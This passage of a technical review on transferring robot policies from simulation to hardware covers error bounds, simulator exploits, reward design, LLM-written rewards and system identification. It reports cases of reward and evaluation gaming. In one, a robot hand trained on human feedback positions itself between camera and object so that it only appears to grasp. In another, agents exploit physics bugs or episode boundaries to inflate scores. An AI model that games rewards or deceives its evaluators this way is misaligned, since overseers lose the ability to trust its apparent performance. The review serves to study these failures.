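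Muratore and colleagues prove that more draws reduce the bias in general, but they treat the real robot as one more draw from the same range. If the simulator has a wrong law or a missing variable, the robot's behaviour may lie outside that range, and extra draws do not reduce that part of the error.

Muratore and colleagues also tested policies on two laboratory machines. One tilts a plate with two motors to bring a ball to its centre, and the other moves a cart along a rail to keep a pole upright. They trained policies on a single model of each machine, using the manufacturer's parameter values, until the policies solved the simulated tasks. On the hardware, they ran 40 trials per policy with the ball and 10 with the pole. The single-model policies failed in all but two of the ball trials and in every pole trial. Policies trained on many varied simulators transferred in most cases.

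These failures fit the theory, but they do not show that the policies depended on a particular error. In further simulated tests, the single-model policies also performed less well when the researchers changed the ball's mass, the friction or the delay before a command took effect. A policy can be fragile in this way simply because it was never trained under other conditions.

### Small errors over many steps

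Errors in the individual steps of a simulation accumulate into an error in the policy's score. The *simulation lemma*, a standard result in reinforcement-learning theory, bounds this accumulated error.

Let every reward lie between 0 and 1. The return is then at most 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 for a discount γ of 0.99. For a given state and action, compare the probabilities that the simulator assigns to the possible next states with the real ones. The *total-variation distance* between them is the largest difference in the probability of any event. If this distance is at most ε for every state and action, then for every policy

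$$\left|J_{\mathcal{M}_s}(\pi) - J_{\mathcal{M}_r}(\pi)\right| \;\le\; \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

To see why, imagine the simulated robot and the real one starting side by side in the same state. A distance of ε means that we can match up their chance events so that they enter the same next state with a probability of at least 1 − ε. After t steps, the chance that they have parted is at most tε. As long as they are together they collect the same rewards, so their expected rewards at step t differ by at most tε. Adding up the discounted differences gives the bound:

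$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, t\,\varepsilon = \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 99 points out of a possible 100. So even when a simulator's probabilities are never off by more than one percentage point, the bound guarantees almost nothing about the return.

The actual worst case is about half as bad, because the sum tε overstates the chance that simulation and reality have diverged, and exceeds 100% after 100 steps. That chance is at most 1 − (1 − ε)^t, which limits the difference in return to about 50. The difference reaches this limit if the simulated robot never falls and collects the full 100, while the real one has a 1% chance of falling at every step and earns nothing afterwards. The real robot's return is then 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50.

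The lemma holds for every policy, including the one an optimizer picks, because ε bounds the simulator's error at every state and action. An average error, such as the dynamics gap defined in the first section, does not provide this guarantee. But guaranteeing that no return is off by more than 1 point in 100 requires a very small ε, about 0.0001.

But the lemma does not predict that policies will usually lose this much. The falling robot loses so much because every error lowers its reward and it never recovers. If a stumble loses only the reward for one step, a 1% chance of stumbling at each step lowers the total by about 1 point in 100. A controller that reads its sensors and corrects its course is often closer to this case, which helps explain why training in imperfect simulators can work.

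Total-variation distance is also a crude measure for physics. Most engines calculate one exact next state. If that state is wrong by a thousandth of a millimetre, the engine has given zero probability to what really happens, and ε is 1. The bound is then 9,900 points when the largest possible gap is 100, so it is uninformative. The simulator with the wrong friction has an ε of 1, yet a slow push still brings the real block to the mark. Other versions of the lemma measure the distance between the predicted and real states, but they assume that nearby states lead to similar results. Contact often breaks that assumption, since a foot that lands a millimetre beyond the edge of a step can miss it.

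### Time steps and arithmetic

A simulator's average error depends on which states are averaged, and the policy affects which states the robot enters. A simulator may be accurate almost everywhere and very wrong in a small region. Training can then produce a policy that keeps the robot in that region all the time.

Researchers have recorded many examples. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects stories from people who work on artificial evolution. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) extends the collection to reinforcement learning and other kinds of AI, mostly with new accounts from the researchers involved.

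The oldest well-known cases come from Karl Sims, who in 1994 evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, with small neural networks to drive the joints. When he selected for swimming, some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly. The program simulated their physics with a simple Euler method, which was accurate enough for ordinary movement, but its errors added up during the twitching and gave the creatures free energy, which drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

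The energy formula in the previous section shows why someone who checked the simulator on ordinary movement, such as slow swimming, would have found it very accurate and missed the fault. With the explicit Euler method and steps of 10 milliseconds, a part that swings at 2 radians per second gains 0.04% in energy per step, while one that swings at 50 radians per second gains 25%. These figures are illustrative and are not Sims's settings.

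Nick Cheney and colleagues ran into a related problem when they evolved soft robots built from small cells. To save computing time, their simulator set its time step by a rule of thumb, using longer steps for creatures with fewer cells. Creatures evolved with very few cells, so the simulator used long, imprecise time steps for them. Their lowest cells sank into the ground between time steps, and the simulator pushed them back out. The repeated pushing made the creatures vibrate and drift quickly across the floor.

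In this case the evolved bodies changed the simulator's accuracy. Testing the simulator at one fixed time step would not have been enough, because evolution could select for a different one. Cheney's team solved the problem by increasing ground damping, requiring a minimum number of cells and changing how the time step was set.

An exploit can also come from the way a computer stores numbers. In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved control software for the system that stops aircraft landing on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable, and two drums apply a braking force. Almost at once, the program produced solutions that looked nearly perfect, even for heavy bombers. Some used a force so large that the number overflowed and the simulator recorded it as zero. The simulator then calculated no stress on the aircraft, cable or pilot, and gave these solutions a perfect score. A real system that tried to apply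 such a force would have wrecked the aircraft.

### Contact and actuation

Sims also selected creatures for jumping. Some evolved to knock two corners of their bodies together, which triggered a bug in the collision code that threw them into the air. Lehman and colleagues report a similar case from the video game NERO, where simulated robots learned to wiggle up vertical walls by exploiting a little-known bug in the game's physics engine.

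A well-known recent example is a hide-and-seek game that Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI built in MuJoCo. They used reinforcement learning to train two teams of simulated agents in an area with movable boxes, ramps and walls. The hiders learned to block the doorways with boxes, and the seekers learned to use ramps to climb over the walls. The researchers had hoped for strategies like these.

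Later the seekers learned to push a box up to a ramp that the hiders had locked in place, climb onto the box and "surf" on it to the hiders' shelter. According to the researchers' account, which Dharna and colleagues reproduce, they could do this because an agent could apply a force to itself whether or not it was touching the ground. An agent on top of a box could therefore move along as if it were still on the ground, whereas a real robot has to push against something else, such as the floor, to speed up. The fault lay in how the designers had modelled the agents' movement, so a more accurate contact calculation would not have removed it.

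The hiders found a fault in how the simulator handled contact. They could force a ramp through the wall by pushing it into a corner of the playing area at the right angle, and the seekers could then no longer use it. MuJoCo's soft contact may have made this possible, although the account does not give the exact cause.

Strange behaviour in a simulator can have causes other than errors in its physics. In 1996, David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen were evolving neural networks to move a simulated robot arm to a target when the process began taking five times as long. A change to the simulator had accidentally disabled the arm's main motor. The evolved networks still got the arm to its targets by slowly turning the elbow away and then whipping it back, so that inertia swung the whole robot round. There is no sign in the account that the simulated inertia was wrong, and a physical arm with a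 broken motor might have managed the same movement.

### Rules about where and when a run ends

A training environment also includes rules that are not part of the physics, such as where the robot may go and when a run ends. Many simulated walking tasks have a height cutoff that ends the run when the robot's torso drops below a certain level. The cutoff saves computing time and makes learning easier. Without it, a robot that walks well for ten seconds and then thrashes on the floor would collect penalties that obscure the value of its earlier steps.

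Sumeet Batra and colleagues removed this cutoff from a simulated humanoid. Their algorithm, PPGA, collects many different ways of moving and sorts them by the fraction of time each foot touches the ground. They had assumed that a value of zero was impossible, because a walking robot has to put its feet down. They told Dharna and colleagues that the humanoid falls over at once, then drives itself forward with its hips while holding its torso and hands in the air. Neither foot touches the ground for more than a tiny part of the run.

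Dharna and colleagues list this among the cases where a policy exploits weaknesses in its environment. It is less clear that it is a simulator exploit, because the account contains no mention of an error in the physics. A physical humanoid might also be able to slide along on its hips, at least on a smooth floor, though this would scratch its casing. The experiment does show that the simulated physics allowed a way of moving that the height cutoff had hidden. The cutoff also ends every training run at a fall, so the policy gets no practice at what to do afterward.

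An early version of the hide-and-seek game had a gap of this kind. The playing area had no edges, so the hiders picked up a wall, held it between themselves and the seekers, and ran backwards forever. The researchers then enclosed the area and added a penalty for leaving it.

Jakob Foerster describes a similar problem in a set of combat tasks based on the video game StarCraft II. His team's agents learned to run out of the zone in which the training program controlled them. The game's built-in computer player, which was quite good, then took over and won the battles. Because the rewards rose, the team at first thought the agents were learning to fight. The team later changed the boundary to prevent the takeover.

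### What collections of anecdotes can establish

These stories are good evidence that simulator exploits exist. A single well-documented case is enough for that, and several of the accounts also identify the cause. After Sims corrected the faults, his creatures evolved ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics, which suggests that the earlier behaviour depended on the faults. Optimization can also be useful for finding bugs that programmers have missed. Feldt's overflow, for instance, led him to propose evolution as a method of testing software.

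These examples also show that similar problems arise with different algorithms. Sims's jumpers came from artificial evolution and the hide-and-seek agents from reinforcement learning, and both benefited from errors in how their simulators handled contact. Optimizers have also exploited learned models and stray effects in physical circuits, which a later section covers.

Another apparent match is weaker evidence. Long before Batra's humanoid, Antoine Cully and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm called MAP-Elites to find gaits for a six-legged robot. In one simulated gait, the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows, with all six feet in the air. Dharna and colleagues treat the two results as a sign that different methods find the same tricks. But Cully's and Batra's algorithms both sorted gaits by foot contact and tried to find one for every value, including zero, so the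 match may be due as much to this shared design as to optimization in general.

Neither collection can show how often exploits happen. Lehman and colleagues chose 32 stories from 90 submissions and call the result a "greatest hits" collection. Dharna and colleagues, who present 26, publicly asked for cases in which AI had surprised its creators, especially in ways that might seem unsafe. Stories chosen for being striking are unrepresentative, for the same reason that the best of 1,000 simulated scores is too high. Nobody knows how many training runs had no exploit, and the collections would look much the same whether exploits affected one run in ten or one in ten thousand. Lehman and Clune helped organize both projects, so the second is a less independent check on the first.

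Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, writes that nearly everyone who works with artificial evolution has seen a sensible-looking fitness function lead to unwanted behaviour. This is useful testimony from someone who knows the field, but not a count of cases. The claim also covers badly chosen goals, which can produce such behaviour even in a perfect simulator.

The anecdotes are even weaker evidence of failure on physical robots, because hardly any of these behaviours ever ran on one. Sims's creatures and the hide-and-seek agents had no physical counterparts. Some of the behaviours are physically impossible anyway, since a real swimmer cannot draw energy from a rounding error and a real robot cannot propel itself without pushing on something else. Only a physical test could show whether the humanoid on its hips or the six-legged robot on its elbows would fail. The Khepera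 controller that relied on exact ninety-degree turns is more direct evidence, because it failed on the real robot.

Anecdotes may also leave out most of the problem. Lehman and colleagues point out that researchers usually fix such bugs and publish only the experiment that finally worked. They advise anyone who trains in simulation to watch the resulting behaviour regularly. This catches obvious errors, such as a creature that flies into the air when it knocks its own corners together. But a walking policy that needs slightly more grip than the real floor provides looks like any other walking policy on the screen, so nobody would think to report it.

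## Rewards written in the simulator's own variables

A policy's score depends on both the simulated physics and the formula that turns the physics into a number. A designer who wants a robot to pick up a brick has to write that formula using quantities the program can compute. The easiest to use are those the simulator already stores, such as an object's position, the force at a contact or the speed of the robot's body. Roboticists call these *privileged* variables because the simulator has exact values for them and the physical robot does not.

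In Popov and colleagues' *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), for example, a robot arm simulated in MuJoCo has 7.5 seconds to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. The program computes the reward from the positions of the bricks and of the *pinch site*, the point where the fingertips would meet if the fingers closed.

| Stage | What the program checks | Reward |
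|---|---|---|
| Approach the brick | Distance from pinch site to brick | 0 to 0.125 |
| Reach the brick | Pinch site is inside a box around the brick | 0.125 |
| Grasp the brick | Brick is at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Carry the brick | Distance from held brick to its place on the stack | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| Stack the brick | Bricks are stacked | 1 |

Popov and colleagues also tried a reward of 1 for a finished stack and 0 otherwise. The arm never learned the task that way, because random movements almost never stack two bricks. It succeeded only with partial credit for reaching, grasping and carrying, and calculating each of these rewards requires the bricks' positions.

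### The same terms on a physical robot

A physical robot can act without the reward, because engineers copy only the policy to it. A privileged variable in the reward may therefore do no harm, as long as the policy can work from the robot's own sensors. But engineers must compute the reward again to measure the performance gap or continue training on the physical robot.

Researchers working with a real robot need cameras or motion capture to measure an object's position. Popov and colleagues point out that, with a real arm, they would need extra instruments to locate their bricks. The fingers may also hide a brick from the camera as they close around it, just when the grasping reward depends on the brick's height.

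A walking robot can estimate its own speed from its joint angles by assuming that the foot on the ground stays still. Suppose the reward is exp(−(c − v)²/σ²), where c is the commanded speed, v is the actual speed and σ is 0.5 m/s. The command is 1 m/s, and the robot moves at 0.7 m/s while its supporting foot slips backwards at 0.3 m/s. The simulator uses the true speed and gives a reward of 0.70. On the physical machine, the same formula uses the robot's estimate of 1 m/s and gives a reward of 1, so further training with that estimate would reward slipping.

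The physics engine also calculates the force under each foot. Many robots have no force sensors there, so engineers infer the force from the motor torques, which also depend on gear friction and the leg's movement.

The policy may lack information too. When the block's friction coefficient could be either 0.3 or 0.4, the best single strike had an average return of −6.25. A policy that receives the coefficient as an input can choose the right strike each time and get a return of 0, but a robot that cannot sense friction cannot run it.

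Engineers often handle this by training a *teacher* policy that receives privileged information, and then a *student* policy to imitate the teacher using only the robot's sensors. *DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) trained a Unitree Go1, a small quadruped, this way. The sensor inputs were joint positions, joint speeds and the direction of gravity, plus a history of recent observations and actions. They did not include the robot's body speed, although the task was to walk at 2 m/s.

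### The right reward with the wrong dynamics

A policy with a high simulated return can perform poorly on the robot for several reasons that need different fixes. If the reward describes what the designer wants but the simulated motion is wrong, engineers have to correct the simulator or make the policy robust to its errors. If the motion is right but the reward describes something else, they have to rewrite the reward. If the reward uses a variable that nobody can measure outside the simulator, they need another variable or another sensor. Dharna and colleagues draw a similar distinction between flawed rewards and flawed environments, but call it fuzzy because the two specify the task together.

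*Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues, 2019) isolates the effect of the dynamics. The researchers trained policies for ANYmal, a quadruped the size of a medium dog, by the same procedure with three different models of its motors. One model assumed that a motor produces any commanded torque immediately. Another combined the motors' control code with measured parameters, and the researchers tuned it for more than a week. The policies trained with these two models could not take a single step on the physical robot without falling, and the robot's limbs shook violently.

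The third model was a small neural network fitted to recordings from the motors. The robot walked using the policy trained with this model, and its average speed error was 2.2%, about one percentage point more than in simulation. The same training procedure worked with a better motor model, so a badly chosen reward cannot explain the two failures.

### A brick on its side and a waist at its limit

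Popov and colleagues counted the brick as grasped once it was 3 cm above the table, because they thought it could get that high only if the arm was holding it. But the program measured the brick's height at a single reference point, and in one version they had chosen the wrong point. The arm learned to earn the grasping reward by flipping the brick over. For example, a point at one end of a six-centimetre brick rises by up to six centimetres when the brick is stood on its other end.

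The designers wanted the arm to grasp the brick, but the reward they wrote was based on the height of a point on it. Nothing in the account suggests an error in the simulated physics. A physical arm can also flip a brick, and a perfect motion-capture system tracking the same point would also record its rise.

They found another problem with the same reward. The arm would hold a brick without stacking it, because letting go ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. Here every variable was measured at the right place, but the two rewards were badly combined.

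*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Bora, 2026) describes similar faults in training a simulated humanoid. One part of the reward used the speed formula above. When the robot is told to stand still, this term becomes exp(−v²/0.5²), which is still 0.85 when the robot drifts at 0.2 m/s. The robot crept forward whenever the command was zero.

The formula is nearly flat around zero, so very slow drift loses almost no reward. Suppose drifting makes balance easier and adds 0.05 to other reward terms for every 0.1 m/s. The total reward is then highest at a drift of about 6 cm/s. Bora added a penalty of 1.5 for each metre per second, which subtracts 0.15 for every 0.1 m/s and makes standing still the best choice in this example. In actual training, the penalty reduced the drift to between 1 and 4 cm/s.

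A policy can push a joint to its limit when the reward leaves that joint out, as happened with the humanoid's waist. Bora removed a penalty on waist rotation that came from the settings for another robot, one that turns at its hips. The new policy then twisted the waist to its 45-degree limit and held it there at every step. The training statistics did not reveal the problem, because this policy earned a higher reward than a corrected one (27.4 versus 25.7) and fell in fewer runs (2.8% versus 5.3%). On hardware, constantly pushing a joint against its stop could overheat the motor or wear it out, but this simulation did not penalize it.

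A poor proxy can also make training advance too soon. Bora's program increased the size of a leg-lifting movement whenever the tracking error, averaged over time and over ten joints, was below 0.25 radians. The robot kept passing this check with both feet on the ground. The logged average was 0.06 to 0.07 radians, even though the hip that should have lifted the leg was off by about 1 radian (59 degrees). An error of 1 radian in one of the ten joints for 30% of the movement adds only 0.03 radians to the average.

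Bora worked alone, with one continuous line of training from a single random seed, and never used a physical robot. The results are good evidence that these formulas can fail in this way, because the arithmetic is easy to check, but they do not show how often other projects have the same problem.

### Variables that nobody can measure

The dexterous-hand experiment in *DrEureka* used a quantity relevant to the reward that the robot could not sense. The task was to rotate a cube in a 16-joint hand as far as possible in 20 seconds. A simulator can score this directly because it stores the cube's orientation, but the policy received only the current and past joint angles.

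The best policy still turned the cube by 9.4 radians on the physical hand, about one and a half turns, compared with 3.2 radians for an existing human-designed setup. So a policy can transfer even when the robot cannot measure what training rewarded, if its sensors carry enough information. But the hand could not have continued this training on its own, because the joint angles alone might not show that the cube had stopped turning while the fingers kept moving. The experimenters would need a camera or some other outside measurement to determine the reward.

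Unlike the cube's orientation, some simulator variables do not correspond to any physical quantity. For example, a designer who wants a gentle grip might penalize how far MuJoCo lets the fingers overlap the object. That depth comes partly from the engine's softness setting and not from any material, so no sensor on a physical hand could measure it. Aljalbout and colleagues add that simplified contact models can produce spurious internal forces. A penalty on grip force would count those too.

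The designer can replace overlap with the total force on the fingertips, which a physical sensor can measure. The reward term then refers to a physical quantity, although the simulated force may still have the wrong value.

### Penalties that stand in for missing physics

Rewards for walking usually subtract penalties for large motor torques, for jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) and for sudden changes in the command. With $\tau_t$ for the motor torques and $a_t$ for the command at step $t$, a typical reward is

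$$r_t = r_t^{\text{task}} - \lambda_\tau\|\tau_t\|^2 - \lambda_a\|a_t-a_{t-1}\|^2,$$

where the designer chooses the weights $\lambda_\tau$ and $\lambda_a$. A jerk penalty has the same form.

Suppose a policy sends 50 commands a second, and the target for one joint jumps between +0.1 and −0.1 radians with each command. Each change is 0.2 radians, so the penalty on the squared change is 0.04 times its weight. A smooth swing of the same size, once a second, changes the target by at most 0.013 radians per command, so its penalty is at least 250 times smaller.

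A designer may penalize abrupt changes in a robot's commands because smooth movement saves energy and makes less noise. Often the penalty also compensates for motor delay that the simulator leaves out. A simulated motor without delay can perfectly follow a target that jumps, but on a physical robot the same commands make the leg shake, and the robot may fall. If the simulator included the delay, these commands would already reduce the task reward, and the penalty would be less necessary.

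Hwangbo and colleagues describe a penalty on abrupt changes in the policy's output that partly made up for a weakness in their fitted motor model. The model used the joint's current state and its states 10 and 20 milliseconds earlier, so it could miss effects faster than 100 cycles per second. The penalty discouraged the policy from sending commands in the frequency range where the model was unreliable.

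A penalty therefore acts as a rough estimate of the simulator's error in scoring a policy. Unlike shrinking every score by the same factor, it can change which policy scores highest. If the simulator overrates policies that send rapidly changing commands, a penalty on such changes moves them down the ranking. The engineer uses knowledge of real motors to design the reward but leaves the errors in the simulated motor uncorrected.

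A penalty on fast or forceful movements also discourages the good ones. Ma and colleagues warn that weighting a safety term too heavily can make a robot overly conservative. Hwangbo and colleagues trained ANYmal to get up after a fall, and it succeeded on the first attempt on hardware. They then raised the success rate to 100% by relaxing the limits on joint speed. Getting the robot to stand up was simple, but they had to change the reward several times to discourage hard impacts and protect fragile parts, and the work took about a week.

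A penalty designed for one robot can also be wrong for the next, as with Bora's waist. A penalty on waist rotation suits a robot that can turn at its hips but hinders one that turns at its waist. Deleting the penalty without replacing it leaves nothing to keep the waist joint away from its limit.

### Language models as reward designers

Choosing terms and weights takes a lot of trial and error, which researchers have tried to automate. *Eureka* (2023) introduced the loop that most later systems follow. A language model reads a description of the task and the simulator's source code, and writes several reward functions as code. The system trains a policy with each one, and a separate fitness function scores the policies. The language model then receives the best reward function and statistics from its training run, and writes new versions.

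*When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) surveys programs that language models write for robots. It reports that Eureka's rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of tasks across 29 simulated environments. That is a strong result for reward design in simulation, but the fitness function also used the simulator, so a reward that encouraged a simulator exploit could win.

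Ma and colleagues note that a simulated robot can often score higher by overdriving its motors, so the search tends to select rewards without a torque penalty. Their system, DrEureka, adds a written instruction to consider safety, stability and smoothness. It also uses the language model to choose which physical parameters to vary during training, and by how much. They tested the resulting policies on a physical Go1 with a target of 2 m/s.

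| Reward | Variation of the simulated physics | Speed on the robot (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka, without the safety instruction | None | 0.00 |
| DrEureka, with the safety instruction | None | 1.21 |
| DrEureka, with the safety instruction | Ranges from the language model, best policy | 1.83 |
| Written by human engineers | Ranges from human engineers | 1.32 |

The first two rows are the most informative because neither policy trained on varied physics. Changing the reward was enough to make the robot walk. The two rewards may differ in more than their penalties, and this is one task on one robot, so the comparison does not show the effect of any single penalty. But it supports the view that a reward can make up for some of what a simulator lacks. The extra knowledge came from the people who wrote the instruction and from the text the language model was trained on.

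Many successors have appeared since. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (Bhamidipaty et al., 2026) built 14 published methods into one framework and compared six of them, only in simulation, with equal training budgets. One method, REvolve, did best on three of the four groups of tasks, but most of the other differences were too small to be clear. Gains shrank with further rounds of revision. The researchers think this is because most of the rewards are weighted sums, and the language models mainly adjust the weights.

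They also checked whether policies with high scores behaved as intended. HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid, has its own reward for walking and crawling, which the language models did not see. Of 67 trained policies, nine exceeded 75% of this reference reward, but the robots flailed wildly, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. The only raters were two of the study's authors, but they had little difficulty deciding, and 70 of their 73 naturalness ratings for HumanoidBench were the lowest possible.

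An unnatural gait may still get a robot where it needs to go, so low ratings alone do not prove that the reward is a poor proxy. More convincingly, the researchers hand-wrote two simple controllers, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place, and both earned about as much reference reward as the trained policies. No learning algorithm was involved, so the reference reward itself does not distinguish walking from rocking in place.

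A more worrying case came from a simulated assistive robot that scratches a patient's arm. One policy scored well on the task's reference reward but at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kg. Physics engines are unreliable in hard impacts, so a physical robot might produce a different force, but the reference reward did not do enough to discourage dangerous forces.

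### Rewards from people and cameras

People can see that a robot is flailing without a formula for it. This suggests taking the reward from human judgment or the robot's observations instead of the simulator's stored state. Camera images are also available on the physical robot, so engineers could compute a reward from them there too.

In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues tested rewards based on human judgment. People watched pairs of short video clips of a policy's behaviour and chose the one closer to the goal. The training program fitted a reward to their choices and trained the policy on it. In one task, a robot hand was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding it. The team described this behaviour in an account that Dharna and colleagues reproduce.

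The people comparing the clips understood grasping, but they saw the scene from only one angle. A hand around an object and a hand in front of it can produce nearly the same image, so a reward that depends only on the image must be nearly the same for both. Training reinforced whichever movement people preferred in the clips. The simulator's own variables, such as the distance between hand and object, would have distinguished the two cases. The team fixed the problem by adding visual cues that helped people judge depth.

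The newer ratings have a similar limit. Bhamidipaty and colleagues compared benchmark scores with human judgments of whether a robot had completed its task. The correlation was 0.78 for tabletop tasks such as pressing a button, but only 0.36 for the assistive tasks and 0.26 for HumanoidBench. The researchers suggest that the correlations were low because people cannot see contact forces on video and find it hard to judge the forward speed of a robot with a strange gait. The low figures may also reflect faults in the benchmark scores, as the rocking controller suggests, so disagreement alone does not show that the people were wrong.

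Replacing the people with a vision-language model, which interprets images and text, makes judgments cheaper but leaves the same difficulty. *RDA* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor to Eureka that uses such a model to rate images of the trained behaviour. Li and colleagues report that its policies followed the task instructions better than those from a Eureka-style baseline, scoring 0.70 against 0.47, although another language model assigned these scores. The survey also cites a test of 13 automatic judges of robot manipulation, in which the best reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing would give 0.5. In the study by Bhamidipaty and colleagues, a vision-language model scored clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome. People noticed the problem and rendered the clips again.

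Human judgment can catch behaviour that no reward term covers, but it cannot replace measurements of things people cannot see. Bhamidipaty and colleagues recommend giving automatic judges relevant measurements, such as the robot's velocity for a speed task, along with the images. In simulation, this brings the privileged variables back into the reward. On a physical robot, someone has to estimate the velocity first, and an estimate based on joint angles will still be too high when the feet slip.

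## System identification: fitting the simulator to the robot

Engineers can use measurements from a physical robot to correct the simulator as well as to score a policy. In *system identification*, they choose the simulator's parameters so that its output matches what the robot did. Aljalbout and colleagues describe it as crucial to successful transfer in navigation, walking and manipulation.

### Fitting the block's friction

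The engineer first decides which parameters to adjust, then moves the robot in ways that depend on them and records the motion. A program repeats the same commands in the simulator with many different parameter values θ. Writing $s_t$ for the state at step t, the program looks for the values with the smallest total squared error:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left\| s_t^{\text{real}} - s_t^{\text{sim}}(\theta)\right\|^2.$$

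The engineer retrains the policy with the fitted values, tries it on the robot, and starts again if simulation and robot still disagree.

Suppose the designer of the block task strikes the real block at 1, 1.5 and 2 m/s and measures slides of 16, 39 and 68 cm. With the original μ of 0.4, the simulator predicts 12.7, 28.7 and 51.0 cm, and the squared errors add up to 407. The best fit, μ = 0.299, reduces the total to 1.5. Retraining with this value gives a strike of 1.71 m/s. The real block, whose true coefficient is 0.3, then stops about a millimetre short of the mark.

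One round is enough here because the same formula holds at every speed. A walking robot usually needs more rounds, since retraining changes how it moves and takes it into states the first recordings did not cover.

### Choosing what to move and what to measure

A recording contains information about a parameter only if that parameter affected the motion. For example, recording an arm that holds still gives no information about its moment of inertia, which affects the motion only when a joint speeds up or slows down. *Probabilistic Inference of Simulation Parameters via Parallel Differentiable Simulation* (2021) cites a long line of work that includes methods for finding which inertial parameters an experiment can identify and for designing "exciting" movements that reveal them. Shi describes a recent method for legged robots, which collects data with the policy that maximizes the Fisher information,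 a measure of how strongly the recordings depend on the parameters.

The robot's sensors also limit what engineers can fit. *Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design for Sim-to-Real System Identification* (2026) fitted a simulator to a Booster K1 humanoid using its joint sensors and an inertial sensor, with no motion capture. It therefore fitted only the motors' delay and gain, and left out the body's centre of mass and inertia. All three methods it compared predicted new recordings better than the uncorrected simulator did.

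Squared error is a poor measure for walking. If the simulated robot puts a foot down slightly early, it will be at a different point in its stride a few seconds later, and the error will be large even though the gait is the same. Dao and Fern (2026), in *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching*, avoid this problem by ignoring the order of the readings. They sort a joint's simulated angles and its real angles by size, then average the differences between values of the same rank. They do the same for joint speeds and for the policy's commands.

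They first tested this between two simulators, where they knew the true values of six friction and inertia parameters. With clean data, every method recovered the values almost exactly. They then added noise to the motor torques and shifted the recordings in time. At the highest noise level, matching distributions gave an average error of 19%. Matching the same kinds of readings moment by moment gave an error of 86%, or 38% when the program was also given the body's true position and speed.

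### Two blocks that resist equally

Even with perfect recordings and the right formula, the data may not determine a parameter. Suppose a robot pushes a block across a table at constant speed and measures the force this takes. The force only has to balance friction, so

$$F = \mu m g.$$

A 1 kg block with μ = 0.4 resists with 3.9 newtons, and so does a 2 kg block with μ = 0.2. Other experiments distinguish the two:

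| Experiment | 1 kg, μ = 0.4 | 2 kg, μ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Push at constant speed | 3.9 N | 3.9 N |
| Push while speeding up by 1 m/s every second | 4.9 N | 5.9 N |
| Strike at 1 m/s and let it slide | 12.7 cm | 25.5 cm |
| Lift slowly | 9.8 N | 19.6 N |

Any mass and friction coefficient whose product is 0.4 kg fits the steady pushes equally well. Recording a thousand more such pushes would measure the product more precisely but would not separate the two factors. The program will still return one pair, which may depend only on where its search began, and its error will be as small as the correct pair's.

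For a policy that only pushes steadily, the choice between the two fits makes no difference. But it matters if the engineer uses the same simulator to train a lifting policy, because the fits differ by a factor of two in the block's mass. A robot trained to lift a 1 kg block with a fixed force would fail to raise a 2 kg block.

Here the formula is right, but too many parameter values fit the data. The sticky table in the second section had the opposite problem, because friction rose with speed and no constant μ fitted every strike.

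### A distribution over parameters

Instead of one best fit, a program can estimate how probable each setting is. It starts with a *prior* $p(\theta)$, the probabilities before seeing any data, and updates it with the robot's recordings $x$ by Bayes' rule:

$$p(\theta \mid x) \propto p(x \mid \theta)\,p(\theta).$$

The result is the *posterior*. For the steadily pushed block, it forms a ridge along the curve μm = 0.4 kg. Aljalbout and colleagues use much the same example to explain why posteriors for robot simulators are often *multimodal*, with several peaks.

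The difficult term is $p(x \mid \theta)$, the probability that a simulator with parameters θ would produce exactly these recordings. Computing it would mean adding up every possible simulated run, which is impractical for a complex engine. *Simulation-based inference* avoids this calculation by running the simulator many times. The simplest version draws random pairs of mass and friction and simulates a push with each. It keeps the pairs whose force comes within, say, 0.1 newtons of the measured 3.9, and these pairs lie along the ridge.

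Rejection sampling becomes slow with many parameters because almost every draw is rejected. *BayesSim* (Ramos, Possas and Fox, 2019) trains a neural network on simulated runs and the parameters that produced them. Given new recordings, the network returns a posterior over the parameters as a mixture of Gaussians.

One of their tests balances a pole of unknown length and mass on a moving cart. Under the posterior, a long, light pole and a short, heavy one could both explain the motion. The "real" recordings also came from a simulator, so the researchers could check the posterior against the true values. Their scores imply that, on average, the density at the true mass was about five times as high as under the prior, while the density at the true length had hardly changed. The recordings therefore provided a good deal of information about the mass and almost none about the length. Ramos and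 colleagues then use the posterior as the range for domain randomization, which the next section covers.

A posterior only compares parameter settings within one simulator. The method relies on *realizability*, the assumption that some setting behaves as the real system does. On the sticky table, repeated strikes at 2 m/s would keep narrowing the peak around μ = 0.326, but the prediction for a strike at 1 m/s would still be wrong.

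### Corrections for errors of form

Changing friction or inertia in a simulator without a spring cannot reproduce the effect of a spring tied across a robot's knee. Dao and Fern tested this in simulation with a Unitree Go2 quadruped. The search for friction and inertia values became unstable, and the policies retrained with those values did far worse than the original policy.

Engineers can instead add a small neural network to the simulator and fit its weights to recordings. Hwangbo and colleagues replaced the motor model of their quadruped, ANYmal, with an *actuator network*, which converts commands and recent joint states into torques. The textbook equations closely describe ANYmal's rigid links, which turn on good ball bearings, but its motors drive the joints through springs, and earlier attempts had not modelled this accurately enough.

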